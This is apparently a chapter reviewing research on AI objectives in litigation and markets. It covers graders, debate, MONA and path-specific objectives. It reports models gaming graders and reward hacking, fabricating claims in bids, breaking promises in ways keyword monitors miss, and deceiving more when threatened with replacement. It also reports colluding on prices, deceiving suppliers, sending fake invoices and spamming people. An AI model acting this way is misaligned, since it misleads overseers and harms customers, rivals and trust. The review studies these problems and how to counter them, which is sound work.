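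Adding one sentence to the instructions asking sellers to claim only what their tools returned was enough to make Gemini's exaggeration mild. This may not work for a model trained on sales. El and Zou's models misrepresented some products despite instructions to stay faithful to the descriptions, and when Wei and colleagues listed the forbidden tactics in the instructions, the benefit faded as training continued. Vendors also write their own agents' instructions and can leave the sentence out.

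Tang and colleagues suggest that the marketplace publish a record of each tool's past results beside its description. Buyers could then check a claim before choosing, and there would be no advantage in describing the contacts database as something else.

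## Ways to keep the objective on the output

A marketplace can publish how well each software tool works because someone can run the tool and count its correct answers. Somebody has to judge a legal brief, and the AI system's reward for writing it depends on who judges it and what they look at. In the damages claim described earlier, an old precedent from the controlling court might hurt the plaintiff's case. Her law firm wants a good brief, but it doesn't want to reward its AI system for hiding the precedent or wearing the defendant down. Researchers have proposed several ways to avoid this, but each leaves a weakness the system could exploit.

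### Experts grade the brief

The obvious way is to have experienced lawyers grade the document. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI uses expert grading to measure AI models' professional work. The benchmark has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and the average task takes a professional seven hours. For 220 of the tasks, experts in the occupation ranked unlabelled work by people and models, averaging over an hour per comparison. The benchmark leaves out tasks that involve communication between people, so nobody replies to the work before the experts rank it.

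A system trained on such grades would gain nothing by exhausting the defendant or finding the judge's blind spots, but it would still gain by pleasing the graders. The GDPval experts considered style and formatting as well as correctness, and they agreed with each other only 71% of the time. The top model in 2025, Claude Opus 4.1, did especially well on appearance, while GPT-5 did better on accuracy. Good formatting is worth having, but if a tidier layout earns as many points as a sounder argument, training will reinforce whichever is easier to produce.

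In *Tools versus agents*, Armstrong found the same difficulty in Karnofsky's tool, which was meant to list plans and summarise each one for its user. If summaries are judged by whether people approve of them, the best-scoring plan might be to kill everyone, summarised as curing everyone. If they are judged against a fixed definition, a powerful optimiser will sacrifice anything the definition leaves out. Armstrong was imagining a superintelligent system, but a law firm faces a mild version of the same choice. Lawyers who grade by how convinced they feel will reward whatever convinces them, while those who grade from a checklist will overlook anything missing from it. The checklist seems less risky, because the firm can add an item when it notices a gap, whereas a misled grader may never find out.

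Some evidence suggests that checklists, or rubrics, make grading fairer. In an experiment described in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), six model configurations answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations and graded the answers. With a rubric, the graders favoured neither their own answers nor longer ones. But the experiment did not train the models on those grades. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a model trained on rubric scores. Its answers increasingly included claims that they met the rubric, even when the required explanation was missing, and the grading model could give such answers high marks. The researchers then required the grader to quote the passage that satisfied each criterion, and removed the credit if the passage was missing or was only a heading. A grader of legal briefs could likewise give credit for a paragraph explaining why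 an unfavourable precedent does not apply, but none for a sentence claiming that the brief deals with all such precedents.

Expert grading is slow, so developers often use models as graders. OpenAI's automated grader agreed with the GDPval experts 66% of the time, almost as often as the experts agreed with each other. In *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which also used GDPval tasks, three grading models gave the same verdict on 72% to 77% of pairs. Such agreement does not show that the graders are right, because they may share a weakness, and a system trained on their verdicts may well learn to exploit it.

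Researchers have disagreed about how readily training on human approval teaches a model to mislead people. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which usually trains a system using a reward model that imitates people's ratings. People had three minutes to judge each answer to a question about a story. They approved more answers after the training, although the answers were no more likely to be correct. In one version of the experiment, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%.

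Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later found serious flaws in the set-up. The software had cut the stories so short that in about 87% of cases the model could not have worked out the answer, and the reward model had not seen the stories at all. Under those conditions, the model could only learn to sound right. When they repeated one version of the training with the full text and a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer earned higher rewards for worse answers. They did not repeat the test on people, and they accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

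The correction is more useful to the law firm than the original finding. Graders who see only the brief can reward it only for seeming plausible. They need the case file, a law library and enough time to use both. The system also needs the case file.

### A simulated opponent replies first

Even a careful grader may miss a weakness that an opposing lawyer would find. The firm could apply the minimax standard discussed earlier by having a second AI system write the opponent's reply, then grading the brief on how well its argument holds up against that reply.

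The method resembles debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge picks one. The proposal assumes that the truth is easier to defend than a falsehood when an opponent is looking for mistakes.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, using questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the stories but the judges could not, and software marked which of the debaters' quotations were genuine. For comparison, some judges heard from a single advocate, who argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer otherwise. The table shows how often judges chose the right answer.

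| Help the judge received | Human judges | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| A single advocate | 78% | 54% |
| A debate | 88% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues also made the advocates more persuasive. Each one drafted up to 16 arguments, and another model picked the most convincing, much as the law office kept the best of forty drafts. This made the model judges less accurate when there was a single advocate, but more accurate when there were two, both selected this way. So in this setting, selecting for persuasion reduced accuracy only when there was no equally capable opponent to respond.

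Part of the benefit came from quotations that the judges could not otherwise see. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used programming and logic problems that the judge could read in full, which is closer to a court with the whole record in front of it. Adding a critic helped in three of five pairings of models, mostly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong answers. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism without checking it. Extra rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are not many, but the pattern suggests that the firm needs one strong reply and a grader who looks up what it cites.

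Debate helps human judges, but they still make many errors. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose little-known scientific and technical topics and arranged for about half the participants to start with a false belief. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while hearing one advocate did not help. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%. Results for model judges were mixed. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

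Style can also sway the verdict. In Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, 369 people each read a debate about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches to add jargon, padding, logical fallacies or an early framing of the case. On average this moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether or not it was accusing the real culprit. The test favoured these tricks because the researchers kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one model judge, and because they left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent could not point out the fallacies or padding. A simulated opponent that reads the actual brief could point out both.

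A brief-writing system also has to argue for whichever side hired the firm. According to *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), models are most persuasive when they defend what they believe, but arguing the opposite can make their arguments more elaborate. Graders should therefore be wary of treating elaborate reasoning as a sign that the brief is right.

All of these experiments tested judges on finished arguments. Training is a harder test for a judge, because the system has thousands of attempts to find what the judge will accept. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model to solve maths problems using reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), with a weaker model as the judge that supplied the grades. When the stronger model trained without an opponent, its grades kept rising while its accuracy fell, because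 it had learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. When it also played a critic that attacked each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic, and stayed near its peak. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%.

The critic also needed restraining. In early trials its objections grew longer, and it won almost every time because the judge favoured length. Limiting it to 150 words solved this but sometimes kept it from explaining a point properly. Kenton and colleagues think that without such limits, training by debate will probably teach the players to exploit the judge. They could measure the problem because maths questions have known answers. A firm that trained a system on briefs would have no such answers to check against and would see only rising grades.

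Freezing the simulated opponent, so that it does not learn during training, gives some protection because the system can't deplete the opponent's money or teach it to give in. The system still has an incentive to influence the opponent's reply, but that reply is only text on the firm's own computers. The frozen opponent works like the separate user model that Everitt and colleagues recommend for the program that suggests posts.

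An opponent that is never updated keeps making the same mistakes. GPT-OSS-120B, the fixed opponent in the coin-splitting game, never learned to reject the claim that scissors beat rock. If the simulated lawyer overlooks decisions from before 1950, the system will learn that it can safely leave out the old precedent. The firm can test the brief against other simulated opponents that the system did not train against, and give every simulated opponent proper research tools. It should be more careful about retraining the opponent on the system's drafts, because if the system's score covers many rounds of retraining, the system could gain by shaping what the opponent learns, as LOLA does.

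### Counting only the argument

Grading and simulated replies leave the real ruling out of the score. A firm may want to include it, because graders and simulators make mistakes that only real cases reveal. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes counting results but giving no credit for some of the ways of getting them.

Their method uses the cause-and-effect diagrams described earlier, in which a control incentive on a variable requires a chain of arrows from the system's decision, through that variable, to its score. A court filing in the damages claim has at least two such chains:

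$$\text{filing} \to \text{judge's view of the argument} \to \text{win}$$

$$\text{filing} \to \text{defendant's money} \to \text{win}$$

A litigation system scored on wins can have an incentive to control both the judge's view and the defendant's money. Argument on the court record is a permitted way for a filing to affect the result, but draining the defendant's money is not. The designer therefore removes the arrow from the filing to the money in the causal diagram and calculates the score without that effect.

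Suppose the firm is choosing between two filings. With filing A, it wins by argument 60% of the time. With filing B, it wins by argument 58% of the time and another 10% of the time because the filing's document requests use up the defendant's money.

| | Wins by argument | Wins by exhausting the defendant | Score on outcomes | Score on argument alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filing A | 60% | 0% | 60% | 60% |
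| Filing B | 58% | 10% | 68% | 58% |

A system trained on outcomes picks B, and a system scored on argument alone picks A. In symbols, the score of a filing $a$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,U(a, Z_{\bar a})\,\right],$$

where $U$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and $Z$ is the defendant's money. The default filing $\bar a$ is an ordinary one without the burdensome requests, and $Z_{\bar a}$ is the money the defendant would have had if the firm had filed that instead. The firm does not have to decide how much hardship is too much, or set a penalty for causing it.

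Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the idea with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but someone is standing in the path, and the agent can push this person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in. If a push is scored as if the person were still in the path, the agent gains nothing by pushing, so it goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, it takes the short way. Similarly, the firm's system could take account of a defendant who lost money for unrelated reasons, but would have no reason to cause the loss.

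Estimating the 58% is the hard part. Court records might show that filings like B win 68% of the time, but not how many of those wins came from argument. Farquhar and colleagues explain that for decisions with effects over several steps, experiments alone can't generally separate the routes, so the designer needs a simulation or further assumptions. Small errors matter in this example, because B comes out ahead if the simulation wrongly credits more than two of B's extra ten points to argument.

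The simplest default is to hold the defendant's money at its level on the day of filing. A more realistic default is to simulate how much would have remained after the firm's usual kind of filing. But if the firm usually overwhelms its opponents with paperwork, this would score every draft against a defendant who was already nearly broke.

Removing the incentive also doesn't rule out the harm. A filing that won 61% of the time by argument and happened to ruin the defendant would beat A. In a simulated recommendation service, Farquhar and colleagues found that their method slowed but did not stop the drift in users' tastes, with little loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations changed tastes somewhat. Farquhar and colleagues consider the method safe only where unintended effects are unlikely to be bad.

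The method also doesn't separate honest argument from misleading argument, because both affect the ruling through the judge's view. Suppose filing C leaves out the old precedent and wins 63% of the time because nobody finds it. All of those wins come through argument, so C scores higher than A. The designer could try to split the route into one for true beliefs and one for false beliefs, but the graders with the checklist would then have to decide which statements mislead. The system would also still gain by learning this particular judge's weaknesses. Its objective remains world-directed, although the method closes one of the worst routes.

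### Approving one step at a time

In a lawsuit, a request that looks reasonable on its own can be part of a campaign to exhaust the other side. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits earlier steps for later results, so if a series of document requests leads to a generous settlement a year later, training reinforces the requests, even if nobody planned them as a campaign.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a way to prevent this in a 2025 paper, *MONA*. The name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Ordinary training, leaving aside any discount for delay, scores step $t$ by

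$$r_t + r_{t+1} + r_{t+2} + \cdots,$$

the rewards from that step and all later ones. MONA scores it by

$$r_t + A_t,$$

where $A_t$ is a supervisor's rating of how useful the step looks for the whole task. The supervisor can think as far ahead as she likes, but she gives her rating without waiting to see what the step leads to. The system learns to take steps that she expects to work, and it gets no credit for consequences that she did not foresee.

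In one MONA experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program itself. Under ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were easy to pass. Under MONA, the tests had to be approved as good tests, and the model did not learn to make them easy. In another experiment, an agent moved boxes around a grid, and a camera determined when to stop it. Under ordinary training, the agent learned to block the camera with one box so that it could push more boxes into a hole than its designers wanted, but it did not do this under MONA.

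For the damages claim, a supervising lawyer would rate each request, motion and offer when the system proposed it. A request for documents that no issue in the case depends on would score badly, even if it might have put effective pressure on the opponent. The immediate reward $r_t$ must also be chosen carefully. In *LegalSim*, a simulation of litigation tactics, the trained system earned points at every turn for the opponent's burden, so it would have learned to impose burdens even if it ignored later turns.

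However, MONA doesn't prevent tricks that succeed within a single step, and writing a brief may be a single step. If leaving out the precedent makes the brief look stronger, a supervisor who doesn't know about the precedent will approve it. The system still gains by impressing her, as it would with any grader. A supervisor who badly wants to win may also knowingly approve a request for its nuisance value. Past outcomes can influence her approval too. If she learns from earlier cases which requests produced settlements and rates new ones accordingly, her approval becomes a forecast of the outcome. The firm could limit this by asking her to record what each request is meant to find and having someone else compare that reason with the request.

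### One system forecasts and a person chooses

The law firm still needs to know how people are likely to react. A lawyer can't advise a client whether to settle without estimating the client's chance of winning. The remaining approach is to let an AI system make such forecasts but not decide how to act on them.

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, separates two ways of optimising advice. Suppose a settlement plan is worth $100,000 to the client if she follows it, and she would get $80,000 if she ignored it. Write $p$ for the chance that she follows the advice, $v$ for the result if she does, and $v_0$ for the result if she doesn't. An adviser scored on results tries to maximise

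$$p\,v + (1-p)\,v_0.$$

If an honest explanation has a 40% chance of persuading the client, the score is $88,000. If hiding the risks raises that chance to 90%, the score is $98,000, so the adviser has a reason to hide them. Drexler instead proposes scoring the advice on $v$ alone, the result if the client follows it, which is $100,000 however the adviser explains the plan. The adviser then gains nothing by manipulating her, and it can set out several plans with their costs and risks and let her choose.

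Drexler's method protects the client but not the judge. After the client agrees to file a brief, the result still depends on whether the judge accepts its argument. If the designer assumed the judge's acceptance too, the best brief would be the one that asked for the most money. The seller's program has the same problem when it assumes the buyer will agree to any price. The method suits advice to the person who makes the decision, because that person can reject the advice without the adviser losing anything.

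The firm can still separate forecasting from writing. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio and colleagues proposed a non-agentic system called Scientist AI, designed to explain the world rather than act in it. One part generates theories that could explain the data, and another uses them to answer questions and states how uncertain the answers are. For the damages claim, one system could write a few drafts to stated standards, while a predictor of this kind estimated how the judge and the defendant would respond to each. A lawyer would then choose among the drafts. The drafting system is scored on the standards and the predictor on its accuracy on past cases, so neither is rewarded if the client wins. The lawyer does want to win, but she has a duty of candour to the court and has to answer for what she files.

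That division disappears if someone automates the choice. A short script could request 10,000 drafts, get a forecast for each and file the one with the highest estimated chance of winning. The writer and the predictor would be unchanged, but the combined system would now search for whatever persuades the judge. If the predictor were forecasting a different judge's ruling, the script might choose a different draft, even though the standards for a good brief were the same.

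The script optimises only a forecast of the ruling. But that forecast includes the brief's effect on the judge, so the more accurate the forecast is, the closer the script comes to optimising the ruling itself.

The search is stronger when there are more drafts to choose from. Suppose the estimated chances of winning follow a bell curve with an average of 50% and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. On average, the best of three drafts would have an estimate of about 54%, the best of forty about 61%, and the best of 10,000 about 69%. Some of the increase would be forecasting error. The rest would come from features that persuade this judge. Those features could be good or bad, and no lawyer can read 10,000 drafts to find out which.

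A lawyer who always picks the draft with the highest score is doing the same search by hand, more slowly. The firm could limit the number of drafts and have her choose one on its merits before she sees any overall estimate. The predictor could still identify passages the judge will probably find unclear. She would rewrite them for clarity, and a reviewer could check that the new version was as accurate as the old.

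This arrangement needs time, which litigation usually allows, since a lawyer may have weeks to choose between drafts. Drexler expects people to keep control of high-level strategy, where an AI system can suggest good options and a person can take a while to pick one. He expects much stronger pressure to hand over decisions in fast work such as missile guidance and financial trading. In trading, a person can choose the program's rules in advance, but must then rely on them to restrain it.

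Drexler also warns that if competing developers measure success by the demand for their systems' advice, the most appealing advice will tend to win even if it is harmful, just as the news stories that attract the most attention are often false. This could happen even if no developer trains a system to be appealing, because customers would choose the systems whose advice appeals to them.

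## What restraint costs when rivals are trained to win

A law firm could adopt all of these safeguards and then face an opponent that uses none of them. In a contest, an improvement is valuable only to the extent that it raises the chance of beating the rival. In most other work, the tools that others use matter little. If a bookkeeping program becomes 1% more accurate, it is about 1% more useful, whatever programs other companies use.

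Suppose two firms pitch for a $100,000 contract and the client scores each pitch out of 100. Both pitches deserve 80, but the client's scores typically vary by two points either way, so each firm wins half the time. If one firm adds an exaggeration worth one point, its chance of winning rises to about 64%. A pitch that looks about 1% better then brings in 28% more money on average, all of it at the rival's expense. If the rival also exaggerates, each firm again wins half the time, and the client has to choose between two misleading pitches. El and Zou warned of this kind of race in *Moloch's Bargain*. The temptation is strongest between close rivals, since one extra point would rarely change the result if the firms were ten points apart.

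### Do tools lose to agents?

Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that competition will drive out AI systems that only advise people. One reason is that people slow these systems down. If human approval accounts for half the delay before each trade, better software can at most double the speed of trading. People also make mistakes. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, people once added a lot by choosing among the program's suggested moves. From about 2007, Branwen writes, teams increasingly won because the opposing human had blundered, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square. He also offers a short proof that an agent should do at least as well as a tool, because it can do everything the tool does and can learn not to act when acting doesn't help. He grants that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the change, but he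 expects the competitive pressure to remain.

The speed and chess examples concern whether a person or a program makes the move. A chess program is built to win whether or not a person clicks the mouse, so removing the person doesn't change its objective. A law firm could let a program file briefs unsupervised while still scoring it on accuracy and reasoning. A person's slowness also matters little when a brief is due in three weeks. But the chess example does show a risk in human review, because a reviewer who is worse than the program will eventually make good drafts worse.

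The proof poses a greater challenge to output-directed objectives. A system that aims at winning can write the honest brief when honesty is the best way to win, and something else when it isn't. With perfect training and an opponent whose behaviour is fixed, it wins at least as often as a system that always writes the honest brief. But opponents respond to what a rival is able to do. In the two-firm market described earlier, a firm that could not change its quantity earned 1,800, while two firms that were free to adjust earned 1,600 each. Similarly, a buyer might pay more to a seller whose agent can't lie.

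That works only if the buyer can check. Cicero seems to have broken fewer commitments than human Diplomacy players, yet people suspected it of lying twice as often as they suspected humans. Training is also far from perfect. Lewis and colleagues' bargaining agent did worse against people than against the program it had practised with.

### Bidding for a contract

*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest much like the two pitches above. Each of its 50 scenarios has a client and two bidders. In one, a clothing brand needs an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. A junior developer would charge $3,500 but needs 21 days, and a senior one needs 10 days but charges at least $6,500. Neither can meet both limits, so an honest bid has to admit a shortcoming. GPT-4o played the client, who saw only what the bidders wrote. Another copy, which was given the facts,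 counted the false claims.

Six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, played the bidders. Even when the instructions didn't mention deception, between 84% and 94% of each model's bids contained a false claim. When the instructions allowed deception, the range was 90% to 98%. Permission hardly affected the win rate, which averaged 6% without it and 7% with it. Ying and colleagues suggest that the models mistook the number of fabrications for persuasiveness. It may matter more that so many bids already contained false claims that permission could make little difference. In another version, the bidders debated each other before the client chose. There, permission could not have raised the average win rate, because both bidders had it and one bidder's win was the other's loss.

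The researchers then let one bidder, but not its rival, adapt. After five rounds, the bidder reviewed the results, its rival's statements and the client's feedback, then rewrote its own instructions once. With no mention of deception in the instructions, its average win rate rose from 6% to 37%, and the share of contests in which it made a false claim rose from 88% to 94%.

This is weaker evidence than it seems that lying helps bidders win. The number of false claims per contest rose only from 3.3 to 3.7, while the win rate rose sixfold. The bidders may have learned to tell better lies, or just learned what the client wanted to hear. The starting win rates are also hard to interpret, because in the single-bid contests the two bidders' rates add up to at most 16%, even though the client was told to name a winner.

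In a smaller experiment with ten scenarios and three models, the researchers advised some bidders to deceive and others to win without lying. Both kinds of advice could work. Gemini won every contest when advised not to lie, and Kimi K2 won 90% when advised to deceive. Deceptive strategies transferred better to new scenarios, where Qwen3-Max won every contest with them but only 67% with the supposedly honest ones. Ying and colleagues conclude that honest strategies are fragile. But by their own count, Gemini and Kimi K2 made more than five false claims per contest when advised not to lie, compared with about 3.7 for bidders with no such advice, so the experiment mostly compared two kinds of dishonest bidder. The advice also included a warning that getting caught would ruin a bidder's reputation, but the client had no memory of earlier contests, so reputations could not carry over between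 them.

Rivalry is one of several pressures that can make models deceptive. *DECEPEVAL* (Xu, Yu et al., 2026) tested nine models on pairs of professional tasks that were identical except that one version added an inducement, such as a threat of replacement or a reward for ranking highly. On tasks that involved using software tools and reporting the results, the inducements raised GPT-5.6 Sol's deception rate from 2% to 37% and also raised the rates of the other eight models. The results combine four kinds of inducement, so they don't show how much competition alone contributes.

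### Promises to rivals

A rival may also act on what a system promises. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in six classic games for three to five players. They told each model what it and the others had publicly announced they would do, then let it choose its real action in private. In one game, each player starts with five tokens and can put any number into a pool, which grows by half and is then shared equally. In a group of three, a player who promised all five tokens but keeps them gains 2.5, and each of the others loses 2.5.

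The models broke their promises in 56.6% of scenarios, and individual models ranged from 29% to 68%. Some of these breaches hurt nobody, as when three players promise to volunteer for a job that needs only one and one of them gains by backing out. Models broke their promises 72.9% of the time when they could profit without harming the group, compared with 38.4% when the profit came at the group's expense. So they showed some restraint towards the others, even though they were told to maximise their own payout.

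Shi and colleagues assigned these promises to the models. The researchers expect that a model willing to break an assigned promise would probably break its own as well, but a model might reasonably treat a promise it didn't choose as less binding. The games also lasted only one round and carried no penalty for breaking a promise. Most explanations for broken promises did not acknowledge the breach. The models may still have known they were breaking a promise, since the instructions asked for only brief reasoning. But a monitor searching explanations for words like "betray" would miss most broken promises.

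### Rival vending machines

Contests between AI-run businesses give the models more ways to treat each other badly. In *Vending-Bench 2*, from the San Francisco start-up Andon Labs, a model runs a simulated vending machine for a year and is scored on its final bank balance. Andon Labs also runs an arena version in which several models keep machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another.

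In an early 2026 round, Claude Opus 4.6 organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. According to Futurism, it also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and sold them chocolate bars at a large markup when they badly needed stock. Reece (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that in July GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded two rivals to charge at least $2.15 for drinks that cost them all $1.50, then cut its own price to $2.14. Sol finished first with about $7,400, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200, according to TechFeed.

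Starting a cartel did not guarantee success, though. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) covers five arena games in which only Claude Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Fable 5 finished last, behind Claude Opus 4.8, which accepted such proposals, and GPT-5.5, which never did. Fable 5 also planned to make a competitor depend on it for supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices.

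Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found none of the lying or power-seeking of earlier Claude models, although Opus 4.8 still fixed prices. It earned much less than its predecessors and lost in the arena to GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, but it lost money mainly through mistakes rather than restraint. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, often left its machine mostly empty, and kept the price of Coke well above its rivals' even after sales stopped. Restraint may have cost it money in haggling, though. Opus 4.7 got suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted, and deceptive bargaining may have helped.

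By September, the models had stopped colluding but were still deceiving suppliers. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports average arena balances of $10,530 for GPT-6 Sol, $8,094 for Opus 5.5 and $7,930 for Grok 4.7. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, Opus 5.5 invented price histories, and Grok 4.7 hid duplicate shipments from suppliers. Since all three deceived suppliers, the ranking can't show how much honesty would have cost.

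In other simulated markets, rivalry can push prices either way. *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026) had five copies of GPT-4 run firms of different sizes. The four largest firms, with 95% of the market, produced less than in equilibrium, which kept the price up. The smallest produced more and profited from their restraint. In *Agent Bazaar* (2026), by contrast, sellers undercut one another until they were charging less than their goods cost.

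### When deception doesn't pay

Real customers have been harder to fool than simulated ones. Bottleneck Labs gave seven models $300 and a computer each and told them to make as much money as possible in 72 hours (*7 AI models ran real businesses*, 2026). Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices for more than $12,000 of work it had not done. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and sent them so much spam that one of them complained publicly. None of the seven models earned anything, including those that sent no fake invoices, so the result is little evidence that honesty is more profitable. A false claim in a product description or legal brief is also harder to spot than a bill for work nobody ordered.

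Deception that works once may not be profitable over time. Suppose two shops sell similar headphones, and each chooses between honest and exaggerated descriptions. The table gives their yearly profits in thousands of dollars.

| | Shop B is honest | Shop B exaggerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Shop A is honest** | A earns 100, B earns 100 | A earns 60, B earns 130 |
| **Shop A exaggerates** | A earns 130, B earns 60 | A earns 80, B earns 80 |

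A gains 30 by exaggerating if B is honest, and 20 if B exaggerates. Both therefore exaggerate and earn 80 each, though they would have earned 100 each if both had been honest. Buyers stop trusting the descriptions, and some buy elsewhere. Miceli-Barone and colleagues saw a similar loss when bargaining agents trained against themselves and reached fewer deals.

If the shops compete year after year, each can stay honest for as long as the other does. A shop that exaggerates then gains 30 once and loses 20 in every later year, because its rival starts exaggerating too. Let $\delta$ be the chance, each year, that the competition lasts another year. The expected number of later years is $\delta/(1-\delta)$, so honesty pays if

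$$20 \times \frac{\delta}{1-\delta} \geq 30,$$

which means that $\delta$ must be at least 60%. The rival also has to notice the exaggeration. Two litigants may never meet again, so this gives them little reason to be honest with each other. Their lawyers have more reason, because they will appear before the same judges for years.

### Rules that bind every competitor

A penalty can do the same job when rivals meet only once. Suppose a regulator catches an exaggerating shop with probability $q$ and fines it $F$ thousand dollars, so the expected penalty is $qF$. Honesty is the better choice whatever the rival does if

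$$qF > 30.$$

If the chance of a fine is one in ten, the fine must exceed $300,000 to deter both shops from exaggerating. That is three years' honest profit and perhaps more than a small shop could pay. If the chance is one in two, any fine over $60,000 is enough. With a $350,000 fine and a one-in-ten chance, a shop that exaggerates against an honest rival can expect $95,000 ($130,000 minus an expected penalty of $35,000), which is less than the $100,000 it would earn by being honest. If the expected penalty is below $20,000, both shops still exaggerate. If it is between $20,000 and $30,000, each shop does best by doing the opposite of its rival, so one exaggerates and the other stays honest.

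If the rule covers both shops and the expected penalty exceeds 30, both stay honest, pay no fines and earn 100 each. If it covers only A, A stays honest and earns 60 while B exaggerates and earns 130. A company that voluntarily restrains its own AI system is in A's position.

The chance of a penalty depends on what enforcers can see and prove. Courts can use software to find hidden text in a filing, but American spoofing law requires proof of intent, which is hard to show when a program learned to spoof on its own. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) cites work by Syrnikov and colleagues on simulated markets in which only strict enforcement curbed collusion between AI agents, though such studies often involve just two agents and fixed rules of interaction.

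The risk of punishment does seem to affect how language models behave. Opus 4.8 turned down one price-fixing scheme as "risky and probably against the rules". Andon Labs thinks it generally refused such schemes because of the possible consequences, whereas an older Claude model had often cited ethics. Fable 5 lied and colluded but would not commit insurance fraud, and Andon Labs speculates that its choices depended on how easily the behaviour could be detected. If so, rules would restrain such models only where enforcement is good.

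The same table could describe a cartel if "is honest" were replaced with "keeps prices high" and "exaggerates" with "undercuts". The sellers would again do better if both kept prices high, but their customers would be worse off. When GPT-5.6 Sol cheated its rivals by charging $2.14, its customers saved a cent. Rules that bind competitors should therefore protect customers and not help sellers keep prices high.

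### The missing comparison

Andon Labs has since tried holding models to the same rules with real money. In its *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three models each ran five real businesses. The rules banned unsolicited messages to potential customers and required easy refunds and delivery within 24 hours (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). No model could get ahead by spamming, but all 15 businesses lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing and came first because it lost the least, an average of $89 per business.

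That contest compared three companies' models, which differ in much more than how their developers trained them. Nobody seems to have measured how much worse a system does against opponents when its developers train it on grades of its output instead of on winning. A fair test would be to train one copy of a model on expert grades and another on results, then put both against the same real opponents, none of whom had taken part in the training.

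Two earlier experiments come fairly close to testing how much a system loses by not being trained to win. Meta's Facebook test compared training on clicks with training to imitate curated rewrites, but the people reading the advertisements were customers, not opponents. Lewis and colleagues tested a bargaining program trained on its score against people with opposing interests, and it did no better than a program trained to imitate human bargaining. Both programs were small and dated from 2017, and the imitating program had learned from ordinary people, not from expert grades.

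The more a shop gains by exaggerating, the stricter the rules need to be. If exaggerating earned it an extra $3,000 instead of $30,000, and the chance of a penalty were one in ten, a fine of just over $30,000 would be enough to deter it.
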